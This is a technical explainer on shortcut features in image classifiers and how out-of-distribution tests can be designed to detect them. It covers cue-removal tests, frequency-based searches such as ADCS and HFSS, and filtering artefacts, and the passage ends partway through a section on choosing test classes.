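# Shortcut features in out-of-distribution test sets, and how to design tests that detect them

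## How a test on unfamiliar images can reward a shortcut

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra", "ox" or "airliner". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of descriptions written by people. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels agree with the ones people gave to a large set of photographs. The source of those photographs, including its typical subjects, lighting, backgrounds and camera angles, is the *training distribution*. To test the network, researchers usually hold back some photographs from the same source and count how many it labels correctly.

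Photographs held back for testing share the incidental patterns of the training photographs, so a network that relies on those patterns passes as easily as one that has learned what the animals look like. Researchers therefore also run *out-of-distribution tests* (OOD tests), which use data that differ systematically from the training data. For a network trained only on photographs, these data may be paintings, sketches, sculptures or toys. But a network that recognises a zebra in a charcoal drawing may still be relying only on stripes, because the drawing has them too.

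### Stripes without a zebra

A *cue* is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the input's class, such as texture, outline, colour or the grass in the background. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the class in the training data but not in the conditions the model has to handle.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) trained networks on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection that includes zebras. A network labelled a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence. It labelled a photograph of a horse, which is built much like a zebra, "ox", with only low confidence for "zebra". Blending the two pictures raised the confidence in "zebra". Wang and colleagues conclude that the network uses mainly texture and ignores almost all of the zebra's shape. They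 attribute this to a frequency shortcut, a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough to recognise a class. Two photographs and a blend prove little, and the horse is weak evidence because "horse" was not among the ten labels and "ox" is a reasonable second choice for a large grazing animal. The person in zebra-patterned clothes is stronger evidence that the network relies on texture.

None of this shows on ordinary photographs. A model's *true positive rate* (TPR) for a class is the share of that class's images that the model assigns to it, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of all other classes' images that the model assigns to it. A model that calls everything "zebra" has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1, so neither number means much alone. For zebra, Wang and colleagues' ResNet18 (a small standard network) had a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.0022 on held-back photographs. It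 found 48 of 50 zebras and mislabelled one of 450 other pictures as a zebra. But the FPR can reveal a stripe detector only if some of the other pictures have stripes, and the other nine classes were things like frogs and container ships.

### Why networks settle on the easy cue

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning" and explained them with a toy task. A small network learns to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to chance when the positions vary, because it has learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training data, as would counting white pixels,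 since the moons are smaller. All three rules fit the training pictures, so the pictures did not indicate which rule the experimenter intended.

The data therefore permit several rules, and which one a network learns depends largely on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules first and often to stop there. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested the strength of this bias with images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. The researchers then scrambled one half at a time across the test images. Scrambling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling the photographs left it essentially unchanged. In the paper's synthetic datasets, networks relied on the simplest feature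 even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones.

These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely. The result also depends on how the networks are trained. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a training method that leads networks to use the photograph half.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the vague idea of a "simple" feature with two properties that an experimenter can vary separately. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each was correlated with the class. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour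 predicted the class better. This would help to explain why networks rely so heavily on backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, and perhaps why they also rely on patterns that cover a whole animal.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, set up tasks in which the proper feature is simple to use and predicts the label perfectly, while the background predicts it correctly only some of the time. Linear classifiers still relied on the background because the training data was imbalanced (many cows on grass, few on sand), which skews the problem both geometrically and statistically. Without those skews, the classifiers ignored the background.

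Would more training data cure it? Sometimes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as choosing the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per label when using it

where N is the number of training examples. Take some invented numbers. A stripe rule costs 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 bit per image; a shape rule costs 5,000 bits and wastes 0.02. The stripe rule is cheaper up to 50,000 images, and the shape rule after that. The catch is that with still more data an even costlier rule can win, one that exploits intricate features of the particular places where the photographs come from, and that rule may fail anywhere else. In their experiments on coloured digits with small watermarks, the networks moved between cues in the order that the theory predicts. A large training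 set is therefore no guarantee against shortcuts, though it may change which shortcut a tester should look for.

### Why a new style need not expose the cue

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate two ways in which test data can differ from training data. In *diversity shift*, one set has features that the other lacks, such as charcoal lines. In *correlation shift*, a feature occurs in both sets but its link with the classes changes, as when grass goes with cows in training and with camels in the test. Only correlation shift turns a learned cue against the model. Ye and colleagues estimated both for well-known datasets, on scales where 0 means no shift:

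| Dataset | What differs from the training images | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style: photo, art, cartoon or sketch | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style, over many classes | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | Which colour goes with which digits | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic and other renditions of ImageNet objects | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Freshly collected photographs | 0.01 | 0.49 |

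How unfamiliar a test set looks is a poor guide to which cues it removes. PACS looks very different from its training photographs, yet the estimate finds no shared feature whose correlation with the classes has changed, so a model loses nothing there by relying on a cue that survives. This does not hold for all artwork, since ImageNet-R shows some correlation shift. ImageNet-V2 shows more than ImageNet-R, although people can hardly tell its photographs from the originals. The estimates deserve some caution because they come from the features of a network that learns to tell the two sets apart. Where the sets barely overlap, as in PACS, they share few features whose correlation with the classes could change. The estimates also describe a whole dataset, so they cannot show whether a particular cue, such as stripes, survived.

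Other benchmarks have the same gap. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that one satellite-image benchmark tests on pictures taken years after the training pictures, but does not reverse the correlations found in training. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that some OOD datasets for question answering were a worse measure of robustness to shortcuts than a plain in-distribution test, partly because the shortcuts were present in both the in-distribution and OOD data. Geirhos and colleagues had said that a good OOD test should have a clear shift, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models, but a designer can meet all three criteria without checking whether the suspected cue is still in the pictures.

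### The arithmetic of a mixed test

Suppose that a share q of the test images keeps the cue and the rest lacks it. Then

overall accuracy = q × accuracy with the cue + (1 − q) × accuracy without the cue

In an invented example with ten equally common classes and q = 0.6, Model A relies on the cue and scores 95% where the cue is present and 10% (chance) where it is absent. Model B scores 60% either way.

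- Model A: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10% = 61%
- Model B: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 60% = 60%

A leaderboard would put the two side by side, with A a nose ahead. Their *cue gaps*, the accuracy with the cue minus the accuracy without it, are 85 points and zero. (A real cue gap means something only if the two groups of images cover the same classes and are otherwise equally hard.)

The ranking depends on q. Model A wins by 86.5% to 60% when q = 0.9 and loses by 27% to 60% when q = 0.2. The two models tie at about q = 0.59. Whoever collects the pictures therefore decides which model looks better, usually without knowing it, because hardly anyone counts how many of the sketches have stripes. A model's accuracies with and without the cue can't be recovered from its total score, because countless pairs of accuracies give a total of 61%, even when q is known. Avoiding these problems requires marking which images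 keep the cue and reporting the two groups separately.

Model B's score of 60% in both groups proves only that stripes don't affect it, not that it has learned shape. If B relies on backgrounds that are equally helpful in both groups, its cue gap for stripes will still be zero.

### Keeping, removing and reversing the cue

In a *cue-kept* test, the cue still points to the right class, as in a watercolour of a striped zebra. A model can score high by recognising either zebras or just stripes, so a high score doesn't show which it does. The test is still worth running because a low score shows that the model fails on the new style even when the cue is present. In that case, a low score on other pictures in that style is no evidence about whether the model relies on the cue.

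A *cue-removed* test takes the cue away. A good score is strong evidence that the model can do without the cue, but a bad score is ambiguous, because the model may have needed the cue, the pictures may be harder, or removing the cue may have damaged something else. For this reason, ImageNet-SCT, the set of 700 renditions that Wang and colleagues built, has some classes that keep a suspected cue and some that lack it. Shah and colleagues' scrambling is similar to removal, except that the scrambled digit is still there, and in a two-class task it points to the right answer about half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Their score, which is near chance, is therefore an average over pictures that keep the cue and pictures that reverse it.

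A *cue-reversed* test makes the cue point to a wrong class. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the standard case, with every cow in a desert and every camel in a meadow. A model that follows the reversed cue is reliably wrong, so it can score well below chance. Removing the cue normally can't produce such a low score, because a model that has lost its only cue guesses. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that, under extreme spurious correlations, models trained in the ordinary way scored worse than chance once the correlation flipped.

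Reversal cannot show that the shortcut is the only cue a model can use. Experiments on texture bias, for example, use pictures with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. A network that answers "elephant" favours texture over shape when the two conflict, but it might still recognise a plain outline of a cat. Reversed pictures are also unusual, and the right answer for some of them is debatable.

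### When is a cue a shortcut?

Calling a feature a "shortcut" implies that something is wrong with using it, but researchers disagree about what. Many write "spurious" instead. Hermann and colleagues call the two terms largely synonymous, though "spurious" more often suggests an accident of a badly built dataset. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12, or 4%, used the word in this sense. In 44% of the papers it meant that the correlation fails to generalise, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a person would not use it. A paper could fall into more than one category.

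Each criterion for a shortcut is hard to apply to a zebra's stripes. One is that the cue fails under a shift, but Bell and Wang point out that no rule generalises to every possible distribution, so every cue fails under some shift and the critic has to name which. Another is that people would not use the cue, but people do use stripes to recognise zebras. They don't use stripes alone, so they would not call striped trousers a zebra.

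The result of the causal test, which appears stricter, depends on whether a feature must determine what the animal is or how a person labels it. A horse painted with stripes is still a horse, so stripes do not make an animal a zebra. But Ye and colleagues define causal features as the ones the labelling rule depends on, and a person labelling photographs surely depends on stripes. A non-causal cue can also be reliable. Bell and Wang give the example of the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but the moon's phase drives both, so one predicts the other well.

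Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, agree that the field has no unified definition of a shortcut and offer a relative one. For a given model, one feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model mistakenly relies on it more, as measured on pairs of images where the two features disagree. They also prove that, if a fully correct feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to it. Under this definition, saying that a model "uses a shortcut" conveys little more than that it makes mistakes, unless one names both the shortcut and the feature it is compared with. Some reliance on a less reliable feature may not be a fault. Hermann and colleagues note that when two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies partly on the less reliable one, and they count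 only the excess as bias.

This is why the definition of a shortcut used here refers to the conditions that the model has to handle. Stripes help to define a zebra, and they are a sound cue for a camera that counts animals in a reserve where nothing else is striped. A test full of striped zebras is fair for that camera. For a photo-search service that will process photos of zebra-print sofas and trousers, stripes are a shortcut, and the test needs to include striped things that are not zebras. To support a claim that the network recognises the animal's shape, a test has to remove the stripes, however typical of zebras they are.

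## Finding the cues a trained classifier relies on

To build a cue-removed test, a designer has to know which cue to remove. Stripes are an obvious guess for zebras, but the cues for container ships and golden retrievers are harder to guess, and nobody could guess them for all thousand classes in the full ImageNet. If the designer guesses wrong, the test removes something the network never used, and the resulting good score is worthless. Designers can replace some of this guessing by splitting the images into *spatial frequencies* and finding which ones the network's answers depend on.

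### How texture, outline and colour appear in a spectrum

The *Fourier transform* rewrites any digital image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of soft parallel stripes across the whole image, with its own spacing, direction, strength (amplitude) and position (phase). A wave's spatial frequency is the number of stripes that fit across the image, so low frequencies are broad bands of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. Adding all the waves together gives back the original image exactly.

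The amplitudes make up the picture's *spectrum*. People usually draw it as a map, with the average brightness at the centre and finer waves further out. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has a map of 50,176 points for each of its red, green and blue channels.

A regular texture repeats at a fixed spacing, so it adds energy at a few places on the map. Zebra stripes vary in width and direction, which spreads their energy over a range of middle and high frequencies. An animal's general outline, a dark mass against a bright field, is mostly in the low frequencies. But a sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, all with their stripes parallel to the edge. Colour appears as differences between the three channels, and the values at the three central points give the picture's average colour.

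No single frequency separates shape from texture. The map also doesn't show where an object is, because shifting the whole image sideways, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite edge, changes the phases but not the amplitudes.

### Comparing the spectra of the classes

Wang and colleagues start with the photographs and leave the network for later. Their measure, the Accumulative Difference of Class-wise average Spectrum (ADCS), compares one class with all the others at each frequency (u, v), where u and v count the stripes across and down the picture:

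E_c(u, v) = average amplitude at (u, v) over all images of class c

ADCS_c(u, v) = sum over every other class k of sign(E_c(u, v) − E_k(u, v))

The sign is +1 if class c has more energy than class k at that frequency and −1 if it has less. With ten classes, the score runs from −9 to 9. If zebras had more energy than eight of the other classes and less than the ninth, the score would be 8 − 1 = 7. The final score is the average of the scores for the three colour channels.

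On ImageNet-10, zebra images had high energy across the middle and high frequencies, as one would expect from the stripes. Hummingbird images had less energy than the other classes at almost every frequency. Container ship images had more energy at the frequencies corresponding to horizontal and vertical lines, and Siamese cat images had more at low frequencies.

The networks also learned to recognize zebras and hummingbirds quickly. During the first 1,200 training steps, Wang and colleagues tested the networks on pictures with only low or only high frequencies. The networks' "zebra" answers were generally right more often than their answers for other classes, and they generally recognized a larger share of hummingbird pictures than of pictures from other classes.

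ADCS takes little compute because it doesn't involve a network, but this also means it can't show what a network uses. It also gives small and large differences the same weight. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against using it to predict which class a network will learn first. It is best for listing possible shortcuts.

A search for the cues a classifier relies on has to cover the whole frequency spectrum, because networks don't always prefer low frequencies. Earlier work had found that preference in regression (predicting a number instead of a class). Wang and colleagues tested for it in classification, using artificial images in four classes and dividing the spectrum into four bands. One class contained waves from a single band. A ResNet18 learned that class first in all four versions of the dataset, even when its band was the highest, which showed that the network picked up whatever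 was most distinctive.

### Deleting one frequency at a time

To find out which frequencies a trained network depends on, Wang and colleagues alter the pictures and record what happens to its answers:

1. Take the images of one class and delete a single frequency from all three colour channels.
2. Measure the rise in the network's *loss*, the number that training minimises. It is high when the network gives the right class a low probability.
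3. Restore that frequency, delete the next one, and continue through the whole spectrum.
4. Rank the frequencies by the rise in loss and keep the top 5%. This mask is the class's *dominant frequency map* (DFM).
5. Filter every test image, from all ten classes, so that only the frequencies in that mask remain. Then compute the TPR and FPR for the class.

When images keep only a few frequencies, a high true positive rate (TPR) and a high false positive rate (FPR) for a class together indicate a frequency shortcut. Those frequencies are enough for the classifier to recognize the class, but they also lead it to assign images of other things to that class.

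With 95% of the frequencies removed, ResNet18 had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.12 for zebra. It still recognised 40 of the 50 zebras, but it labelled 53 of the 450 other pictures "zebra", up from one before the removal. For container ship the rates were 0.54 and 0.19, or 27 of the 50 ships and 85 other pictures. (With only 50 images, a TPR of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.67.) Siamese cat had the same TPR as zebra but an FPR of only 0.04. The network could recognise the cats from a few frequencies and rarely mislabelled other pictures as cats, and Wang and colleagues do not list this as a shortcut for the plain ResNet18. They give no cut-off for a "high" rate and pick out the classes whose rates stand out.

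They repeated the procedure with two larger networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and with three kinds of *data augmentation*, which alters the training pictures so that a network relies less on their incidental features. AutoAugment combines operations such as rotation and colour changes. AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture. SIN replaces the textures of objects to emphasise their shapes. Each cell in the table gives the TPR and then the FPR on filtered images.

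| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.80 / 0.04 |
| ResNet50 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.04 |
| VGG16 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.66 / 0.04 |
| ResNet18 + AutoAugment | 0.26 / 0.01 | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.01 |
| ResNet18 + AugMix | 0.16 / 0.01 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.34 / 0.03 |
| ResNet18 + SIN | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.55 |
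| ViT-B, with the masks from ResNet18 + SIN | 0.46 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.25 | 0.82 / 0.22 |

ResNet50 mostly lost the zebra shortcut but had one for airliners (0.54 and 0.22), which ResNet18 did not. AutoAugment weakened the shortcuts for both zebra and container ship, though accuracy on unfiltered photographs was 86% instead of 92%. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut and strengthened the one for ships. SIN removed both, but the network then labelled 246 of the 450 other pictures "Siamese cat". Wang and colleagues describe this as a shortcut based on shape, which is plausible because the training made texture unreliable. A list of cues therefore applies only to one trained network, and a designer who changes the training has to make a new list.

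ViT-B is a transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and relates them to one another. Wang and colleagues reused the masks from ResNet18 with SIN to test it, and they conclude that shortcuts can transfer between networks. That fits the result for the Siamese cat but not the one for the container ship, where ViT-B had a TPR of 0.92 with a mask that gave the original network only 0.06. ViT-B can hardly have inherited that shortcut from the original network. The ship result does show that the frequencies the mask keeps are enough for ViT-B to recognize most container ships.

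The choice of 5% also matters more than it should. For zebra and ResNet18 the results are fairly steady, with the TPR rising from 0.38 at 1% to 0.80 at 5% and 0.90 at 10%, and the FPR staying at about 0.1. But for "ox" in the network trained with SIN, the TPR and FPR were 0.74 and 0.40 at 1%, 0.06 and 0.05 at 5%, and 0.94 and 0.39 at 10%. Each larger mask contains the smaller ones, so a shortcut appeared, vanished and came back as the network got more of the image. A designer who looked only at 5% would have missed it, and one who looked only at 1% might have attributed the result, perhaps correctly, to the strangeness of the images.

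### Searching for frequencies that work together

Deleting one frequency at a time can miss important cues when they are redundant. Suppose two frequencies each carry enough information to identify an ox. The network's loss is 0.1 with both or either one, and 2.3 (pure guessing among ten classes) with neither. Deleting either frequency alone doesn't raise the loss, so both rank at the bottom, even though the network can only guess when both are missing.

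Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore test groups of frequencies. Their method, *hierarchical frequency shortcut search* (HFSS), first divides the 224 × 224 spectrum into squares of 56 × 56 frequencies, a grid of four by four. It draws 500 random selections, each with 60% of the squares, filters a sample of training images with each selection, and records the loss for every class. For each class, the selections with the lowest loss go through to the next stage. There the search divides what is left into squares of 28 × 28 and again keeps 60%. The squares then shrink to 14 × 14, 8 × 8, 4 × 4 and 2 × 2, and the number of random selections grows to 2,000 in the last stage. After six stages the share of the spectrum that remains is

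0.6⁶ = 0.047, or about 5%

and the best selection for each class becomes its DFM. The 2023 method ranks frequencies by the damage that their absence does to an otherwise complete picture. HFSS ranks groups of frequencies by how well the network performs with nothing else.

HFSS is much faster than the older method because it covers all the classes in one pass over the images. Searching ResNet18 on ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand classes, took about 220 hours on one graphics card. The researchers estimate that the older method would take 8,500 hours, a figure they scaled up from ImageNet-10 without running the full search. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, they report half an hour for HFSS and seven and a half hours for the older method.

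HFSS counts a class as subject to a shortcut if its TPR on filtered images exceeds a threshold. The table gives the number of such classes out of 1,000. CCT is a compact transformer that also uses convolution, the sliding filters that the ResNets rely on.

| Network | TPR above 0.1 | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
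| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |

Very strong shortcuts are rare and weak ones are common, so the number of classes with a shortcut depends on how strong a shortcut must be to count. For ResNet18, the number ranges from 1 to 343. It also changes with the size of the mask. After three stages, with 22% of the frequencies left, 642 classes had a TPR above 0.5. But the researchers found that such pictures look almost the same as the originals, apart from some artefacts, and a network that labels a recognisable picture correctly isn't taking a shortcut in any useful sense.

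The results also vary somewhat from run to run, because the search is random. The researchers repeated the ImageNet search three times for each network. It found weak shortcuts consistently but could miss some of the strong ones, which a test designer would care about most. On CIFAR-10 they compared a thorough search of 15,000 selections with a quick one of 70. The quick search took about a two-hundredth of the time and also found most of the weak shortcuts but missed stronger ones.

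#### Dropping the false positives

A larger problem is that HFSS does not use the FPR. On ImageNet-10, the 2025 paper counts a filtered TPR of at least 0.6 as a strong shortcut. By that rule, the 2023 masks for ResNet18 reveal shortcuts for zebra and Siamese cat. The 2023 paper, which also used the FPR, had named zebra and container ship from the same measurements.

HFSS found strong shortcuts for six of the ten classes, including ox, whose TPR rose from 0.02 with the old mask to 0.90. HFSS may have solved the redundancy problem, or the network may label many filtered pictures "ox" whatever they show. The 2023 results give some reason to suspect the second explanation, since VGG16 labelled 36% of non-ox pictures "ox" with a 1% mask, and the network trained with SIN labelled about 40% that way. The TPR can't distinguish between these explanations because it is calculated only from pictures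 of oxen.

On ImageNet-1k, "window screen" was the only class for which ResNet18 recognised more than 90% of the filtered photographs. It recognised 94% of them, compared with 66% of the complete photographs. Wang and colleagues infer that the network relies mainly on the dominant frequencies for this class. That may be right, but a picture reduced to a few frequencies can easily look like a mesh. If the filter also makes photographs of other objects look like window screens, the 94% is weak evidence of how the network recognises real ones.

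Computing the FPR would require filtering all 50,000 test images with each of the 1,000 masks, or 50 million classifications. At an assumed 2,000 images a second, this would take about seven hours, compared with 220 hours for the search. A sample of the other classes would also be enough.

### When texture is the signal

Texture has been the suspected shortcut so far, because people recognise zebras and ships largely by shape. But a microscope image of tissue has no object with an outline, and pathologists look at the texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images of this kind, showing colorectal tissue, fabrics, and ground surfaces such as grass or leaves.

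They used the *discrete cosine transform*, a relative of the Fourier transform used in JPEG compression. It arranges the waves in a square, with the lowest frequency in the top left corner and finer waves towards the bottom right. Waves on the same diagonal are about equally fine, and the researchers treated each diagonal as one component. Grouping by diagonal is a compromise between broad bands, which hide detail, and single frequencies, which would take too many training runs.

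They deleted the lowest diagonals from both the training and test images, one more at each step, and trained a new network from scratch each time. Separately, they deleted one diagonal at a time from only the test images of an already trained network and recorded the fall in accuracy as that diagonal's contribution. They use the term *low-frequency shortcut* only when a network's accuracy depends mostly on a few low frequencies and a network trained without those frequencies does better on ordinary test images.

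Tissue, fabric and terrain met both conditions with a ResNet-50. Deleting low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10% on test images from the same source as the training images. On tissue, it rose from 84% to 88%. On terrain, average accuracy across six training settings rose from 69.0% to 76.0% with one diagonal deleted and to 76.8% with four deleted.

Almost all of the terrain gain thus came from the first diagonal. In a cosine transform, that diagonal contains only the corner coefficient, a single number per colour channel that represents the channel's average. The networks improved mainly because they could no longer use the photograph's overall colour and brightness. This fits Şirin and colleagues' description of the low frequencies as background features such as shading and camera effects. Deleting the low frequencies from only the brightness or only the colour information helped less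 than deleting them from both.

The gains were larger when the test images differed from the training images. Artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, cut the accuracy of the ordinary networks by as much as 70%, and training without low frequencies recovered up to 40%. In a collection of everyday photographs sorted by background (such as grass, rock or water), accuracy on a background absent from training rose by up to 8%. The gains were inconsistent on blurred images. Blur damages fine detail, so it hardly affected the ordinary networks, but the retrained networks rely on that detail and did worse than the ordinary ones in some cases.

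On CIFAR-10, the comparison dataset, whose classes are objects with shapes, accuracy depended on many more frequencies, and deleting the lowest ones raised it by only 0.6%. The fabric images were an exception to the main finding, because two small transformers lost accuracy without the low frequencies. On satellite and galaxy images, networks depended heavily on low frequencies, but deleting them lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by about 1%, so they are not shortcuts by the researchers' definition. The deletion did raise accuracy on corrupted images by 3% to 7%.

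Retraining gives this study an advantage over HFSS because it shows that a better rule was available in the same photographs and that the network had not learned it. A filtered TPR shows only that some rule works.

The results for *foundation models*, large networks already trained by others on huge datasets, are harder to interpret. Şirin and colleagues kept these networks fixed and trained only a final layer on top.

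| Model | Images | Effect of deleting low frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| DinoV2 (86 million parameters) | Terrain | Accuracy up by as much as 1.5%, and by 4% on corrupted images |
| DinoV3 (840 million) | Terrain | Stable at first, then falling |
| CLIP (151 million, trained on pictures with captions) | Terrain | Sharp fall |
| Hibou-L (300 million, trained on tissue) | Tissue | Stable at first, then falling |
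| CONCH (307 million, trained on tissue images and text) | Tissue | Sharp fall |

Only DinoV2 relies on a cue that meets the definition of a shortcut. Şirin and colleagues say that CLIP and CONCH are heavily biased towards low frequencies, and the measured contributions support this. In CLIP, the four lowest diagonals accounted for 14%, 8%, 15% and 11%. But the frozen part of these models was trained on complete images, so some of the drop in performance may come from the altered images being unfamiliar. The small ResNet-50 was trained on altered images from the start. After the deletion, it scored 88% on tissue, above CONCH's 82% and close to the 90% of Hibou-L, which is more than ten times its size.

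### Filtered pictures are strange pictures

Any method that removes part of an image can mislead if it tests a network that wasn't trained on such images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this problem for the common practice of blacking out patches in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out a random half of the patches in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions also changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, so a changed prediction was poor evidence that the missing patch had mattered.

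They did not test frequency filters, but the parallel with "window screen" and "ox" is clear. Wang and colleagues take a high FPR for a class as a sign of a shortcut, but it could equally mean that the network defaults to that class for images it can't identify.

Jain and colleagues largely removed the bias by using transformers, which can skip a patch altogether. Frequencies can't be skipped this way, because each one spans every patch. Training the network on pictures with missing patches also reduced the bias, and Şirin and colleagues' retraining does much the same for frequencies. But retraining produces a different network. Its results show which cues the photographs offer, whereas the designer wanted to know which ones the original network uses.

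An easier check is to vary the mask. Suppose the classifier changes its label to "zebra" for 12% of the other pictures under the zebra mask. If it also does so for 11% under random masks of the same size, or under the airliner mask, then "zebra" is a default answer. If it does so for only 1% under those masks, the zebra frequencies are causing the label changes.

Another approach is to add to the picture instead of removing parts of it. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) adds noise to ImageNet pictures in one frequency band at a time and measures how much recognition suffers. People were sensitive to a band one octave wide (the highest frequency is twice the lowest). The networks' bands were two to four times wider, so noise that had no effect on people impaired the networks. Noisy pictures are also unusual, but testing people on the same pictures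 shows which failures are peculiar to the networks. The method measures a network's overall sensitivity, so a designer would need another method to find the cue for a particular class.

### Enough to recognise a class, but not the only way

Even with a perfectly natural filter, if a network recognises zebras from 5% of the frequencies, this shows only that those frequencies are sufficient. The network may still use the other 95% when they are available.

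A network can classify images accurately from pixels in which people rarely recognise the object. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took each CIFAR-10 picture and deleted, step by step, the pixels a network needed least, until 5% were left. A ResNet18 classified these remnants with 94.8% accuracy, against 95.2% for complete pictures. With a random 5% of the pixels it scored 10%, which is chance. People scored about 19% on the selected pixels.

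The researchers then gave the same remnants to a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting values. This network and two other designs each had an accuracy between 25% and 30%. The pixels that are enough for one ResNet18 are therefore usually not enough for the other, although both classify complete pictures equally well. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pictures contain many different patterns that a network could learn to use. They also trained new networks on the remnants alone, and these reached about 95% accuracy on remnants of new pictures, so the patterns are real regularities in the data, not just quirks of the network that selected them.

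Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that even a strong frequency shortcut need not be the only information a network uses. Their example is CCT, which had the most shortcut classes of the four networks. In the classes with the strongest shortcuts, CCT did better on complete images than on filtered ones, so it was also using information that the filter removed.

A complementary test deletes the 5% of frequencies that the filter keeps, and leaves everything else. Suppose two networks both recognise 80% of zebras from the dominant frequencies alone. With those frequencies deleted, one still recognises 95% of the zebras and the other 20%. The first has another cue it can use, so a test that removes stripes may not lower its accuracy at all. The second probably has no other cue, although the deletion could also have damaged one. Şirin and colleagues' contributions come from deletions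 of this kind, but they delete one diagonal at a time, so they can still miss a cue that has a backup on another diagonal.

### Turning a mask into a cue that people can see

A DFM is a list of frequencies, which a designer can't use to search for images on, for example, a museum's website. The designer has to look at the filtered pictures and name the visible pattern that remains, such as stripes, upright lines or a pale body with a dark face. The exact frequencies matter less than this pattern, which is more stable between runs. When Wang and colleagues ran HFSS five times on CIFAR-10, the masks differed in their exact frequencies, but the filtered aeroplanes showed similar stripe-like features at different angles.

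The name is a guess until someone tests it on ordinary pictures. The photograph of the person in zebra-patterned clothes was such a test because it was unfiltered. For container ships, an equivalent test might use a photograph of containers stacked on a quay.

Frequency masks cannot reveal some cues. They don't record position, so they can't show where grass, sky and other backgrounds lie in a picture. Small objects are even harder to detect because their energy is spread thinly over most of the spectrum. For these cues it makes more sense to delete pixels, as Carter and colleagues did with a network trained on the full ImageNet. The pixels that were enough for the network to predict "pizza" lay mostly on the plate and the table, those for "giant panda" included bamboo, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky. Wang and colleagues mention an older photograph collection in which a fifth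 of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source, and networks used the tag to recognise horses. A frequency search could easily miss the tag, but anyone looking at the pictures would quickly notice it.

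## Choosing test classes that keep or remove a cue

Once the designer has named a cue, such as stripes, the test needs some pictures that have it and some that lack it. Striped zebras are easy to find, but artists and toymakers rarely make zebras without stripes, so Wang and colleagues used pictures of horses instead in ImageNet-SCT. A test class that stands in for a related training class is a *test proxy*, and all ten classes of ImageNet-SCT are proxies.

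### The ten pairs

Each class has 70 *renditions*, meaning depictions other than ordinary photographs, such as sketches and toys. Because networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely more on texture than on shape, Wang and colleagues mostly chose proxies that resemble the training class in shape but not in texture. The exceptions are military aircraft, car and fishing vessel, which they chose for their similar texture.

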